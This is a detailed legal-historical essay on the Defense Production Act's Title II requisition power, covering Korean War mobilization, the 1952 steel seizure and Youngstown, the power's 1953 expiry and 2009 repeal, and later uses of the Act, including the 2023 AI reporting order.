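The administration responded to shortages mainly by paying for more capacity. In the same September order that withheld requisition power from the military, Truman let the Army, Navy and Air Force guarantee private loans to their contractors. He also let the General Services Administration buy metals and install government-owned machines in private factories. If the government could get the machines, it could equip the shell factory without taking anything from the tractor manufacturer. On August 28, 1951, Truman set up the Defense Materials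 Procurement Agency to buy metals and minerals and to commit the government to future purchases. By the mid-1970s, according to Bell, the government had backed more than 1,700 loans under Title III, worth over $4 billion.

Officials also simply asked for help. In 1952 the Defense Production Administration, whose head held most of the requisition power, published in the *Federal Register* its request that the Illinois Manufacturers Defense Pool operate as a production pool for small businesses.

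These methods were slow at first, but they produced a great deal. Bell reports military deliveries of $8 billion in the second quarter of 1952, six times the rate of June 1950. Factories were making more than 800 military aircraft a month, three times as many as in 1950, and over 300 medium tanks. Yearly investment in new plants and equipment rose from $17.8 billion in 1950 to $24.1 billion in 1952. These figures make it hard to argue that the lack of requisitions held the mobilization back much. But they are national totals, so they would not show whether a particular contractor waited a year for a machine it could have had in a month through requisition.

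### Whether the threat alone made a difference

The power to requisition could affect bargaining even if the government never used it. An owner who turned down a fair offer risked losing the goods anyway and having to sue for full payment. The Act encouraged this pressure because the government had to try fair means first and could cite section 201 while doing so. If the threat had always worked, the records would show no requisitions.

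There would also be none if owners never considered Title II. Evidence from negotiations, such as a letter in which an official mentioned requisition or a company memorandum that gave it as a reason to settle, could distinguish the two explanations. Bell describes no such exchange.

Indirect evidence suggests that the threat of requisition was weak against companies that made defense goods. Toolmakers resisted expanding production throughout 1951, even though the government could have requisitioned their stock at any time. Their dispute was about future output, and requisition could not make a company build more machines. The steel companies rejected the government's proposed wage settlement in March 1952, and the government did not use Title II to take their mills. Suppliers already faced a fine or prison for willfully refusing a priority order, so the prospect of losing some stock, with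 compensation, may have added little pressure.

The threat is more believable against owners for whom a priority order was poorly suited, such as the tractor manufacturer or a dealer holding scarce metal. Even then, the Army's negotiator could not carry it out alone, because Commerce, and later the Defense Production Administrator, made the decision. An owner who knew this might reasonably have doubted that another agency would take the trouble to requisition forty machines.

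A researcher could test the claim by comparing the terms such owners accepted before and after the power ended on June 30, 1953. The result would be hard to interpret because by then, according to Bell, defense production was meeting current needs and the government had less reason to pressure anyone.

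## The 1952 steel seizure and the decision not to use Title II

The clearest statement officials made about Title II concerns the 1952 steel seizure, when they declined to use it. On April 8, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his constitutional powers, although section 201 gave him a way to take factories. Eight weeks later the Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful, and several justices counted it against him that he had not used the laws available to him.

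The dispute began in November 1951, when the United Steelworkers asked for changes in pay and conditions in the contract to replace the one ending on December 31. Truman referred it to the Wage Stabilization Board, which could recommend a settlement but not impose one, and the union put off its strike. The union accepted the Board's recommendations of March 20, 1952, but the companies rejected them. They wanted any rise in wages covered by a large price increase, which Truman believed would wreck the government's price controls. On April 4 the union called a strike for one minute past midnight on April 9. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the government, and the union called off the strike. The companies obeyed under protest and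 sued.

### Why the administration passed over section 201

Truman's order, which FindLaw (2024) reproduces with the Court's opinion, invoked "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and his position as Commander in Chief, but it named no statute. The government's *Brief for Petitioner* (1952), filed in the Supreme Court under Solicitor General Philip Perlman, explains why the order left out section 201. It says that conditions in April would have justified condemnation under section 201(b), the part Congress had added in 1951, but that the procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

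Perlman's team gave no timetable to support this, perhaps because their aim in that passage was to persuade the Court to refuse an injunction, which a court normally grants only if money would not adequately repair the harm. The companies could sue for money in the Court of Claims, but under the usual rule the government owed compensation only if the official who took the property had authority to do so. The team cited section 201 as the source of that authority. They argued that because Congress had let the President take property for defense, the companies had a good claim for compensation even though he had used a different method.

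Their best precedent was *Hurley v. Kincaid* (1932). A landowner tried to stop Army flood-control works on the Mississippi that he said would flood his land. He argued that the government first had to condemn the right to flood it and deposit money with a court. The Supreme Court refused to stop the works, because he could sue for the same compensation afterwards even if officials had skipped a required step.

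If the Court had applied this reasoning to the steel mills, the safeguards in section 201(b) would have become nearly optional. The government could have taken any factory without filing a case or depositing any money, and left the owner to sue for compensation. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, did not accept the reasoning. He replied that earlier cases cast doubt on whether an owner could recover anything in the Court of Claims for an unlawful taking.

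The government's complaint about a cumbersome procedure was also awkward because its own Justice Department had asked for that procedure. According to a footnote in the *Brief for Petitioner*, the department proposed the 1951 amendment for "convenience and efficiency" and to follow the normal practice for taking land. The steel companies inferred instead that Congress had taken special care to protect owners. The government's lawyers added that Congress had not meant the amendment to obstruct the government, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it was unusable in a crisis.

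### What condemning the mills would have required

The legal test for condemning a mill was easier to meet than the test for requisitioning machines. Justice Felix Frankfurter (1952) attached to his concurring opinion a table of laws that had authorized seizures, which lists the two halves of section 201 separately. To condemn real property, the President had only to deem it "necessary in the interest of national defense". The table lists the three findings only under requisition, so Truman would not have had to show that he had exhausted every other means of getting the mills.

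The remaining steps were harder. To be safe, Truman would first have signed a new order letting Sawyer condemn property. Government lawyers would then have had to file a separate declaration of taking for each mill, in the federal court for the district where it stood. They could have asked for only the temporary use of the mills, which section 201(b) covered. That would have suited Truman, who wanted the seizure to end as soon as the wage dispute did. The government would have deposited its estimate of the compensation with each court, and the owner would have received three quarters of it immediately and could still have claimed more.

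Suppose officials had estimated that three months' use of one mill was worth $2 million. They would have deposited $2 million, and the company would have received $1.5 million at once. If the court had later set compensation at $2.4 million, the company would have received the remaining $500,000 of the deposit, another $400,000 and interest. The government would have had to find the money for a similar deposit for every mill before taking possession of any.

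Truman's order required no deposit. The companies went on collecting revenue and paying bills in their own names, and could still pay dividends. Perlman's team doubted that the seizure had cost them anything, and argued that it had benefited them by preventing a strike. Condemnation would have forced the same administration to set a price in advance, probably a high one, for the use of the mills. Money may therefore have been as much of an obstacle as time, though the lawyers did not give it as a reason.

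Even after taking possession of the mills, the government would have needed ore, coal and scrap to run them. Because these are movable goods, officials would have had to use the requisition half of section 201, which required three findings, to take the companies' stocks. They could have avoided this by leaving the companies to supply and run the mills, as Sawyer did, but only if the companies cooperated.

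Using Title II would also have brought the wage dispute no closer to an end. Frankfurter's table lists no rule on pay or working conditions for property taken under section 201, so Sawyer would have had no instruction from Congress under section 201(b) about what to pay the steelworkers. By contrast, a 1943 law on wartime strikes had kept existing terms in force at seized plants unless the War Labor Board approved a change.

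### Whether condemnation was really too slow

Condemnation probably could not have prevented the strike if the government had started work on April 4. Its lawyers would have had four days to prepare cases in many districts, and one cautious judge could have left a large mill idle. The Puerto Rican electricity case of 1942 had taken three weeks, though it involved only one company.

But the government had much more than four days' warning. The union had first planned to strike on December 31, and its postponements gave the administration another 99 days. If the government had filed on March 21, the day after the Board reported, and moved at the pace of the Puerto Rican case, it would have had possession on April 11, two days after the deadline. An early filing might have wrecked the wage talks, since each side would have begun calculating what it could get from the government instead. But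 officials could still have quietly drafted the papers and estimated the deposits in January.

The Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law, offered another way to gain time. Burton's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* described its procedure for strikes that endangered national health or safety. A board of inquiry investigated the dispute, and a court could then order a 60-day cooling-off period, followed by 20 days for the workers to vote on the employers' last offer. That was enough time to condemn many mills. The government replied that Taft-Hartley could not have stopped a walkout at midnight on April 8. This is a fair objection to starting the procedure on the last day, but a much weaker one to starting it in March.

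The harm from a short stoppage is less certain than the government claimed. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett swore that losing steel production even briefly would endanger American troops in Korea. Henry Fowler, who ran the National Production Authority, said that some ammunition plants would slow down at once because they had little steel in stock. Other manufacturers would feel the effects later, depending on their stocks, though he expected total output to fall quickly. A delay of a few days would therefore have had quite different effects from a delay of three weeks.

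After the Court ruled, the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days. If condemnation had moved as quickly as it did in Puerto Rico, it could have ended the strike more than a month early, provided the workers had returned to work for the government as they had in April. The administration still did not use section 201(b), which suggests that slowness was not its only objection to condemnation.

### How the justices used the unused statutes

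Black began with the rule that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. He found two statutes that let the President take property. One was section 201, and the other was section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which let a President seize a plant that refused or failed to fill a compulsory defense order. Black noted that the government admitted it had not met the conditions of either, and he quoted its complaint about section 201(b).

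The government's admission was a little narrower than Black made it sound. Its lawyers conceded that Truman had not followed the procedures, but insisted that the defense need behind section 201(b) was real. This made no difference to Black, who held that a need did not entitle the President to invent his own procedure.

Black's opinion also relied on the fact that Congress in 1947 had rejected an amendment to the Taft-Hartley Act that would have allowed seizures in emergencies. He concluded that Truman had made a law by choosing a policy and ordering officials to carry it out, and that under the Constitution only Congress can make laws. On this reasoning the seizure would have been unlawful even if Congress had never passed section 201. The statute mattered to Black because it ruled out one possible source of authority.

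The other justices in the majority gave the statutes more weight. Frankfurter counted at least sixteen occasions since 1916 on which Congress had authorized seizures, always with limits. He treated the 1947 debates as a deliberate refusal to grant seizure power, as binding as a prohibition written into the Taft-Hartley Act. He also rejected the idea that the Defense Production Act had since given the President that power. Title V of the Defense Production Act, on labor disputes, relied on voluntary settlement, and Congress had never considered using seizure to force one.

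This leaves some doubt about whether Truman could have used section 201(b) even if he had followed every step. A company could have quoted Frankfurter to argue that Congress never meant condemnation as a way of ending strikes. The government could have answered that section 201(b) required only that the property be needed for defense, with no exception for a mill that a strike was about to close. The Court did not have to decide, because nobody had filed a condemnation case.

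Burton thought the controlling fact was that Congress had prescribed procedures for this kind of emergency and left seizure out of them. The President had declined to use Taft-Hartley, tried the Wage Stabilization Board instead, and seized the mills when that failed. Justice Tom Clark agreed with the result but did not join Black's opinion. He accepted that a President could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had laid down no procedure for it, but otherwise the President had to follow that procedure. Clark relied on *Little v. Barreme*, an 1804 case in which the Court held a naval captain liable for capturing a ship sailing from a French port. The captain was following the President's instructions, but Congress had authorized captures only of ships sailing to French ports.

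Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, dissented and drew the opposite conclusion from the laws Congress had passed. Congress had committed the country to arming its own forces and its allies and to holding down prices, and a steel shutdown would have damaged both programs. Vinson thought the President's duty to carry out those programs let him keep the mills open until Congress decided what to do. Truman had reported to Congress the morning after the seizure and offered to accept its decision, and no statute expressly prohibited the seizure.

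The government's lawyers had made a similar argument about Title II itself. They said that by providing for requisition and condemnation, Congress had shown that it did not object to drastic interference with private property for defense. Congress had allowed such interference, but only under certain conditions, including the deposit, and Truman's order met none of them.

### Jackson's three categories

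Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General, gave the most useful account of why an unused statute weakens a President. He thought that presidential power varies with what Congress has done, and sorted cases into three groups:

1. The President acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and everything Congress can delegate to him. A court would give a seizure of this kind "the strongest of presumptions".
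2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President has only his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority. The result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
3. The President acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb", because he has only his own constitutional powers, less any that Congress has over the subject. A court can uphold him only by finding that Congress had no right to act on the matter at all.

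Jackson ruled out the first category because the government conceded that Congress had not authorized this seizure. He ruled out the second because Congress had already legislated on the subject. It had provided for the seizure of plants that failed to fill compulsory orders, the condemnation of facilities under section 201, and the Taft-Hartley procedure for strikes that threatened the general economy. Truman had used none of these. That left the third category, under which the seizure failed.

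Seizing the mills could therefore have fallen into the first category or the third, depending on how the President did it. If he had filed a declaration of taking and made a deposit, he would have acted with Congress's authorization. Because he did neither, section 201 became evidence that Congress wanted him to use a different procedure. The slowness of that procedure did not help his case, since Congress could weigh speed against the protection of owners when it wrote the law.

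### Taking property after *Youngstown*

After this decision, a President who wants to take private property inside the United States for defense generally needs a statute, so the President lost real power when Title II expired. Suppose the Army wanted the tractor manufacturer's forty installed milling machines. In June 1953, an official who made the three findings could have requisitioned them and expected a court to uphold the requisition. In July, after Title II expired, the government would have had to find another law that covered the machines or rely on the President's own powers, as Truman had.

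Justice William Douglas, who joined Black's opinion, reasoned that the government must pay for property it takes and that only Congress can raise the money. Congress therefore has to authorize a seizure beforehand or approve it afterwards, and a President who acts alone can't be sure that Congress will agree to pay.

A defender of presidential power can answer that *Youngstown* settled less than this. Truman had intervened in a lawful wage dispute, and Congress had considered allowing seizure in such disputes and refused. When Black rejected the Commander in Chief argument, he was addressing the taking of property "to keep labor disputes from stopping production". Burton expressly left open what a President could do about an imminent invasion or threatened attack. Frankfurter declined to decide whether a President could make a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved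 it. Clark accepted some emergency power, and the three dissenters would have upheld this seizure. According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, only Black and Douglas insisted that the President needed specific authority in a statute or the Constitution.

This answer is convincing for a sudden attack. If the Army had to commandeer trucks to evacuate a city, few judges would require a deposit. It is much less convincing when the government wants a machine or a factory for months or years, because there is usually time to ask Congress. Jackson's reasoning also extended beyond strikes. Even assuming that the country was at war, he denied that the military could take property without legal support because it was "important or even essential for the military and naval establishment".

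The expiry of Title II gives the President one new argument. He would no longer be bypassing section 201's procedure, so he could claim that Congress is silent on seizure and that he belongs in Jackson's second category. Whether a court would agree depends partly on why Congress let the power end. Frankfurter treated the 1947 refusal as a prohibition because the debates showed that Congress had considered seizure and decided against it. A judge could read the expiry the same way if Congress ended Title II because it did not want Presidents to have the power, but the claim of silence would be easier to make if Congress simply thought the emergency had passed.

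## Why Congress let Title II expire in 1953

Congress knowingly ended Title II but gave no reason in the law. President Dwight Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, explained at length why he wanted to end wage and price controls, and later accounts have tended to group requisition with them. His message and the text of the 1953 law best support the simpler explanation that Congress kept the powers the defense program was using and let the rest lapse. The idea that Congress was reacting against the steel seizure has much less support.

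### How the end date moved

In the 1950 Act, Congress set Title II to expire on June 30, 1952, along with Titles I, III and VII. The titles on prices and wages, labor disputes and credit were due to expire a year earlier. Congress therefore initially grouped requisition with the powers for getting defense goods made rather than with the controls on the wider economy.

The 1950 Act would also have narrowed Title II in its last year. After June 30, 1951, the government could have used it only to help carry out defense contracts signed by then. An official could have requisitioned the tractor manufacturer's milling machines for a shell factory under a contract from May 1951, but not under one from August. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 69* (1951), a joint resolution, postponed this restriction by a month, and on July 31 Congress replaced the whole clause. For that month, the resolution also barred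 new or lower price ceilings, except some on farm goods. It put no such limit on requisition, which suggests that prices were already more contentious.

In a February 1952 message, Truman asked Congress to extend the Act for two years (Truman Library, 1952). Congress extended it for one year in *Public Law 429* (U.S. Congress, 1952), which Truman signed on June 30, the last day before the powers ran out. In a statement the next day, he noted that Congress had changed little in the provisions on production and allocation (Truman Library, 1952).

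The notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix* record the later changes to the expiration dates. Until 1953, Title II was always set to expire on the same date as Titles I and III.

| Date of the law | End date for Title II | End date for Titles I and III |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 1950 | June 30, 1952, but only for existing defense contracts after June 30, 1951 | The same |
| June 30, 1951 | June 30, 1952, but only for existing defense contracts after July 31, 1951 | The same |
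| July 31, 1951 | June 30, 1952 | The same |
| June 30, 1952 | June 30, 1953 | The same |
| June 30, 1953 | June 30, 1953 | June 30, 1955 |

The last row comes from the *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* (Public Law 83-95). Title II would have ended that night even if Congress had not mentioned it. But section 11 of the new law lists Title II by number among the titles that were to end, so the drafters had not simply overlooked it. The same list gives April 30 as the end date for Titles IV and V, a date already two months past, so the list was partly a record of what had already lapsed.

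### What Eisenhower asked Congress to keep

Eisenhower said in his State of the Union address of February 2, 1953, that he would not ask Congress to renew wage and price controls when they expired on April 30. He argued that direct controls dealt with the symptoms of inflation and not its causes, that they had not kept down the cost of living, and that free prices would serve the country better. He also thought that employers and unions could settle wages best without the government, except in extreme cases.

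Nearly all of this is about prices and pay and has little bearing on requisition. Someone could accept all of it and still want the government to be able to take forty milling machines and pay for them.

Eisenhower said that controls on materials and products should end as well, except for defense priorities and controls on "scarce and critical items" that defense needed. He promised to recommend a law continuing those exceptions after June 30. Title II's requisition power could belong with either the controls he wanted to end or those he wanted to keep, because it is a control over materials but its most natural use is to obtain scarce items. He did not mention requisition when he discussed controls, so it is unclear from the speech whether he wanted to keep it.

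He also said that if the freer economy and the indirect controls proved insufficient, he would promptly ask Congress for whatever legislation he needed. That promise is a reason not to keep unused powers in reserve, and it fits Title II better than anything he said about inflation, although he was talking about prices when he made it.

Eisenhower moved quickly to lift controls he had criticized. On February 6 he ended all wage and salary controls and lifted price controls on many consumer goods, including meat, as The Charlotte News reported that day. Time's *The Economy The New Freedom* described the change as a conscious move toward a freer economy. The February order dealt with pay and prices, and section 201 stayed in force for almost five more months, so the end of Title II was not necessarily another step in the same direction.

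### The fight over standby controls

Congress also considered keeping economic controls in reserve. The Senate Banking and Currency Committee held hearings on two bills from December 27, 1952, to April 1, 1953, and published the hearings as *Standby economic controls* (1953). S. 753 would have provided "standby economic controls", and S. 1081 would have provided authority for "temporary economic controls".

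S. 1081 became law on June 30, 1953. Its official purpose was still to provide authority for temporary economic controls, but the final text contains no power to set prices or wages. Congress had evidently dropped the idea without updating the description. The two chambers did not reach agreement easily. Their negotiators produced one report on the bill on June 16 and another on June 30, the day the President signed it and Title II expired. Both reports are titled *Defense production act amendments of 1953* (House of Representatives, 1953).

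An argument about standby powers could easily have extended to requisition, because the government might go years without needing it. If a member of Congress gave a reason for ending Title II in particular, it is most likely in the committee reports, the floor debates, the Senate hearings or the House hearings of May 21 to June 2, which fill 374 pages in *Defense production act amendments of 1953* (U.S. Congress, 1953).

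Arthur Flemming, director of the Office of Defense Mobilization, testified on the first day of the House hearings. Nicastro cites him as one of the policymakers who credited the Act with increasing the country's productive capacity and improving its economic performance. This was a good argument for keeping Title III but not Title II, which could not add to capacity.

### What the rest of the 1953 law suggests

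Congress's aims are clearer from the other changes it made on June 30, 1953. It replaced its 1950 declaration that normal civilian production and purchases "must be curtailed and redirected" with a milder statement that the mobilization effort still required "some diversion" of materials and facilities to military use.

Congress also narrowed Title I. The President could no longer use allocation to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he found that the material was scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that defense needs could not otherwise be met without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Congress also narrowed the definition of "national defense" to military and atomic energy production or construction, military aid to foreign countries, stockpiling and directly related activity.

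Congress also prepared for a smaller program in other provisions. It revised the rules on loan guarantees for contractors whose defense contracts the government was ending, and allowed help for borrowers converting back to civilian production. It also provided for moving surplus metals bought under the Act into the national stockpile.

These changes reduced the government's power over civilian business while preserving its ability to place defense orders and pay for new capacity. Ending Title II fits this pattern, because the government could requisition working machines from a company with no defense business, as it would have from the tractor manufacturer. But it is only an inference that Congress ended Title II for this reason. Congress could have kept requisition under tighter conditions, as it did with allocation, and it gave no reason in the law for choosing otherwise.

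### Four possible reasons

Officials had rarely if ever used Title II, so few agencies would have had a reason to defend it, and that may well have made it easier for Congress to drop. But lack of use cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress had renewed the power in 1952, after almost two years of evidence that officials were relying on other methods. Neither Eisenhower's speech nor the 1953 law mentions lack of use.

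**The end of the war** is the reason closest to what official historians have written. Nicastro told Congress in 2024 that the four titles lapsed "as the Korean War drew to a close". But that describes the timing, and it covers price controls, labor disputes and credit as well as requisition. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *The Defense Production Act of 1950, Before Passage of P.L. 113-172* also treats the four titles as a group and gives no separate reason for ending requisition.

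The provisions on ending contracts and returning to civilian production support this explanation. But the fighting continued until the armistice on July 27, four weeks after Title II expired. In February, Eisenhower had described the situation as neither a full emergency nor peace, and Congress kept Titles I and III for two more years. The approaching end of the war helps explain why Congress wanted a smaller Act, but not why it let the requisition power expire.

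The timing is evidence against the idea that Congress let Title II expire because the steel case made it distrust seizure. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on June 2, 1952, and four weeks later Congress extended Title II for a year. According to the list of amended sections in the 2010 Code, Congress did not change the wording of section 201, though it did amend provisions on wages and labor disputes. In the same law it repealed the power to control consumer credit, so it was willing to remove a power it no longer wanted.

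Congress could also have ended Title II early without Truman's agreement. The 1950 Act let it terminate any section by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the President does not sign, but Congress did not use this power on section 201.

A defender of the explanation could reply that Congress had little time in June 1952, with the whole Act about to expire, and that the Congress of 1953 was different because Republicans had won control of both chambers in November. Distrust of seizure may have influenced some of those Republicans, but showing that it did would require a statement from someone involved in the decision, and the text of the 1953 law contains none. A member of Congress who disliked the seizure could as easily have concluded that the country needed a proper statute for taking factories, since Truman had bypassed Title II.

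Congress may have let Title II expire because the government had other powers it could use. It could still issue priority orders, and it could seize plants under the Selective Service Act. Congress could reasonably have thought that these powers covered most of what defense required, and Eisenhower's request to keep defense priorities is consistent with that. The evidence is indirect, however, because Eisenhower did not compare requisition with the alternatives, and the 1953 law contains no such comparison.

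The most likely explanation combines parts of these. The new administration wanted fewer controls, the war was winding down, and the officials running the defense program were getting what they needed by other means, so Title II could lapse without strong opposition. Someone had to ask for an extension, and Eisenhower's public request in February did not clearly include Title II.

If a President ever claims a power to take property without a statute, an opponent could point out that Congress named Title II and let it expire while extending the titles around it. The President could answer that declining to renew a power is weaker evidence than the 1947 debates Frankfurter relied on, unless the 1953 hearings or debates contain a similar rejection of seizure.

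### From "Omitted" to "Repealed"

The 1995 edition of the U.S. Code lists section 201 (Code section 2081) as "Omitted", while the 2010 edition lists it as "Repealed". The listing changed because section 2(a)(2) of the Defense Production Act Reauthorization of 2009 (Public Law 111-67) repealed Title II. President Barack Obama signed that law on September 30, 2009.

The Code's editors left out the text of section 201 and labeled it "omitted" because it had stopped having effect in 1953, but Congress had never struck it from the Act. The label did not change the law, because this part of the Code was only a compilation and the acts Congress had passed remained the authority.

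The sentence that ended Title II on June 30, 1953, stayed in the Act for the same 56 years. When Congress renewed the Act, it changed the date in a different sentence, which covered Titles I, III and VII. Dozens of renewals therefore never brought requisition back, even before the repeal.

The 2009 repeal of Title II appears to have been routine cleanup of expired law. Senators Christopher Dodd and Richard Shelby introduced the bill on September 16, and both chambers had passed it by September 23, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill also repealed the other lapsed titles and replaced the old list of end dates. The repeal is therefore weak evidence that Congress had any new objection to requisition in 2009.

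Before the repeal, Congress could have revived Title II with a short law that replaced "June 30, 1953" with a later date. It had revived the rest of the Act in a similar way after it expired on October 20, 1990, by passing a renewal that became law on August 17, 1991, and applied from the day the Act had lapsed. Both chambers would still have had to pass such a law, and the President would have had to sign it unless Congress overrode a veto. The President could not have changed the expiration date by executive order, because all authority under Title II had ended in 1953.

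Since the 2009 repeal, Congress can no longer restore the power just by changing its expiration date. It would have to write the power again or expressly revive the old text. Repealing the 2009 repeal would not restore it, because under a general rule of federal law, repealing a repeal does not revive the earlier act unless Congress expressly provides for it. Even an express revival would need a new end date, or the 1953 one might come back too.

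## How the government has managed without Title II, 1953 to 2026

Since Title II expired in 1953, the government has had no general power to take movable private property for defense. It kept narrower powers over uranium, ships, communications and factories whose owners refuse military orders, and for most other needs it has relied on priority orders and money. Between 2023 and 2026, officials used or considered using the surviving titles against AI companies. The February 2026 dispute with Anthropic was the only case in which they wanted something that Title II might have given them and Title I probably could not.

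### The taking powers that survived

The power most similar to section 201 is in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lets the government requisition source material, mainly uranium and thorium. For movable property, an owner who rejects the government's price comes under the same 75 percent rule as in Title II. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also order that a licensed reactor be run, or send in people to run it, and must pay just compensation for any damage. The President could use Title II without a declaration by Congress.

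Section 18 of the Selective Service Act is also still in force. It lets the President seize a plant that refuses a compulsory defense order, but only if the order is for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program.

The Army could therefore order new milling machines from the toolmaker, and the President could seize the toolmaker's plant if it refused. The Army could not order milling machines from the tractor manufacturer, because it does not make them. The Army might order shells from the tractor plant, if the plant could make them, and the President could seize the plant if the manufacturer refused. But section 18 gives the President the power to operate a plant, and does not clearly let the Army unbolt forty machines and move them to another factory.

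| Law | What the government can take | When |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Uranium and thorium; the operation of licensed reactors | Reactors only after Congress declares a war or emergency |
| Selective Service Act of 1948, section 18 | A plant that refuses or fails to fill a compulsory military order | After the refusal or failure |
| Military procurement law dating from 1916 | A plant that refuses a compulsory order | In war, or when war is imminent |
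| Merchant shipping law | Ships that American citizens own | After the President proclaims an emergency or a defense need |
| Communications Act of 1934, section 706 | The use or control of wire communication facilities and their equipment | After the President proclaims a war or threat of war |
| Federal condemnation laws | Land and buildings | Through a court, for a purpose Congress has authorized |

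Owners of land and buildings gained less than other owners when Title II ended, because the powers in the table's last row remain. An official whom Congress has authorized to acquire real estate for a public use can still condemn it, and can file a declaration of taking to get it early. No law in the table is a general replacement for Title II when it comes to movable goods held by someone who uses them, such as the tractor manufacturer's machines.

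Section 706 of the Communications Act covers facilities for wire communication. A court would have to read that phrase very broadly to include a data center that trains AI models, because its main function is computing. Still, section 706 is the statute a government lawyer seeking power over a data center would be most likely to try, since data centers connect to wire networks.

### The power to seize stays with the President

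The Defense Production Act lapsed in 1990 while the United States was sending forces to the Persian Gulf. On January 8, 1991, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12742, which let officials keep placing compulsory orders under section 18 and similar laws. He divided the ordering power among the Secretaries of Agriculture, Energy, Transportation and Commerce, but expressly withheld "the taking authority". If a company had refused an order, officials would have needed the President's approval to seize its plant.

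Truman, by contrast, had delegated the whole requisition power in 1950. Bush's order does not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that seizing a factory had become rare and politically serious after *Youngstown*, while ordering goods was routine. The 2012 order that now delegates the Defense Production Act's powers does not cover requisition, because Congress had already repealed Title II.

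Federal emergency planners also prepared for a war in which the remaining powers would be too weak. By the 1980s they had drafted a bill, the Defense Resources Act, for a President to send to Congress in a major emergency. It would have restored broad economic controls like those in the lapsed titles, reportedly including requisition, but Congress never enacted it. Having the draft ready saves a few weeks of writing, but until Congress passes it, a President who takes property is in the same legal position as Truman when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

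### How far an order can go before it becomes a taking

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used Title I to do some of what Title II had once allowed. In late March 2020 the FBI found a Brooklyn seller holding about 192,000 N95 respirators. The Department of Health and Human Services had already listed respirators as scarce under the Act's hoarding section, which forbids people to accumulate listed goods beyond their reasonable needs or to hold them for resale above prevailing prices. The department ordered the seller to supply the respirators to the government, paid him their pre-pandemic fair market value, and sent them to health workers in New York and New Jersey.

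This was very close to a requisition for the seller, who lost the goods within days at a price the government chose. But the department could do it because he was selling them. A hospital that had bought a reasonable supply of respirators for its own nurses would not have been hoarding, and a priority order would have been poorly suited to obtaining them. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it keeps only for its own use, if it has filled no orders for that item in two years. The tractor manufacturer's milling machines fit that exception almost exactly.

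In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency expressly relied on the allocation power to stop exports of certain respirators, masks and gloves. Officials could hold a shipment at the port, then release it, send it back to the domestic market or buy it with a priority order. The Defense Department's statement to Nicastro that nobody had invoked the allocation power since 1974 therefore cannot be right for the government as a whole.

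Neither measure produced a leading court decision on when an order becomes a taking, but two Supreme Court cases suggest an answer. *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) concerned a 1942 order that closed gold mines so that miners and equipment would go to more useful work. The Court held that this was not a taking, because the government had not occupied or used the mines. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government had required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for it, and the Court treated this as a physical taking. So the government can probably forbid a use of property, or change the order in which a company serves its customers, without paying the owner, but it probably has to pay if it acquires the goods itself.

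An order giving the government all of a plant's output for a year is a harder case. The most useful precedent is *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931). During the First World War, the government ordered a Niagara power company to deliver all the power it could produce. The company complied by cutting off water that a paper mill had a right to use, and the mill stood idle for months. The Court held that the government had taken the mill's water right, although no official had entered the mill.

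An owner in that position could ask for compensation. It could also argue that Title I does not authorize takings at all, because Congress put the power to take property in a separate title and later repealed it.

The government can also use Title I to direct a facility's operation when the owner doesn't object. GovInfo's *Defense Production Act*, an official index to the proceedings of Congress, lists House remarks of March 17, 2026, on an Energy Department order to restart oil production at the Sable Offshore pipeline in California. Sable wanted to restart the pipeline and California regulators were blocking it, so the government was using the Act against a state. The order is therefore weak evidence of what Title I could do to an unwilling company.

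### Paying for what the government wants

Since 1953 the government has responded to most shortages by spending money. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since the 2020 fiscal year, $10 billion of it in a single pandemic law. For 2027 the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion more, over twice that seven-year total, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

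Senators have looked for further ways to pay for defense production. *Forging a Modern Strategic Production Base* (Inside Government Contracts, August 2025) described a Senate committee's plan to turn the Pentagon's existing Industrial Base Fund into a separate set of production tools modeled on the Act. The Pentagon would have controlled these tools directly. The committee wanted to give the military more power over defense production, and it based its plan on a fund rather than on requisition.

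Buying what it needs takes the government time, as it did in 1951, and requires a willing seller. Both problems are worse for AI computing than for most goods, because a new cluster takes time to build and a company may value its competitive position in AI above any price the government would offer.

### The 2023 order on AI safety reports

President Joe Biden was the first to apply the Act to AI developers. In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any model was known to have used at the time. The companies had to report their training plans, who owned the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large compute cluster had to report its location and computing power.

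Biden relied on the Act's power to gather information, in section 705 of Title VII. Critics objected that Congress had written the section to support defense production, not to supervise a technology. Defenders could point to its wording, which lets the President obtain whatever information he considers necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. No court settled the argument. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before the rule took effect.

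Officials did not need Title II for the order, because they wanted to know what companies had, not to own or run it. An official who wanted to requisition a cluster would, though, first need a list of the largest ones and their locations.

### The February 2026 ultimatum to Anthropic

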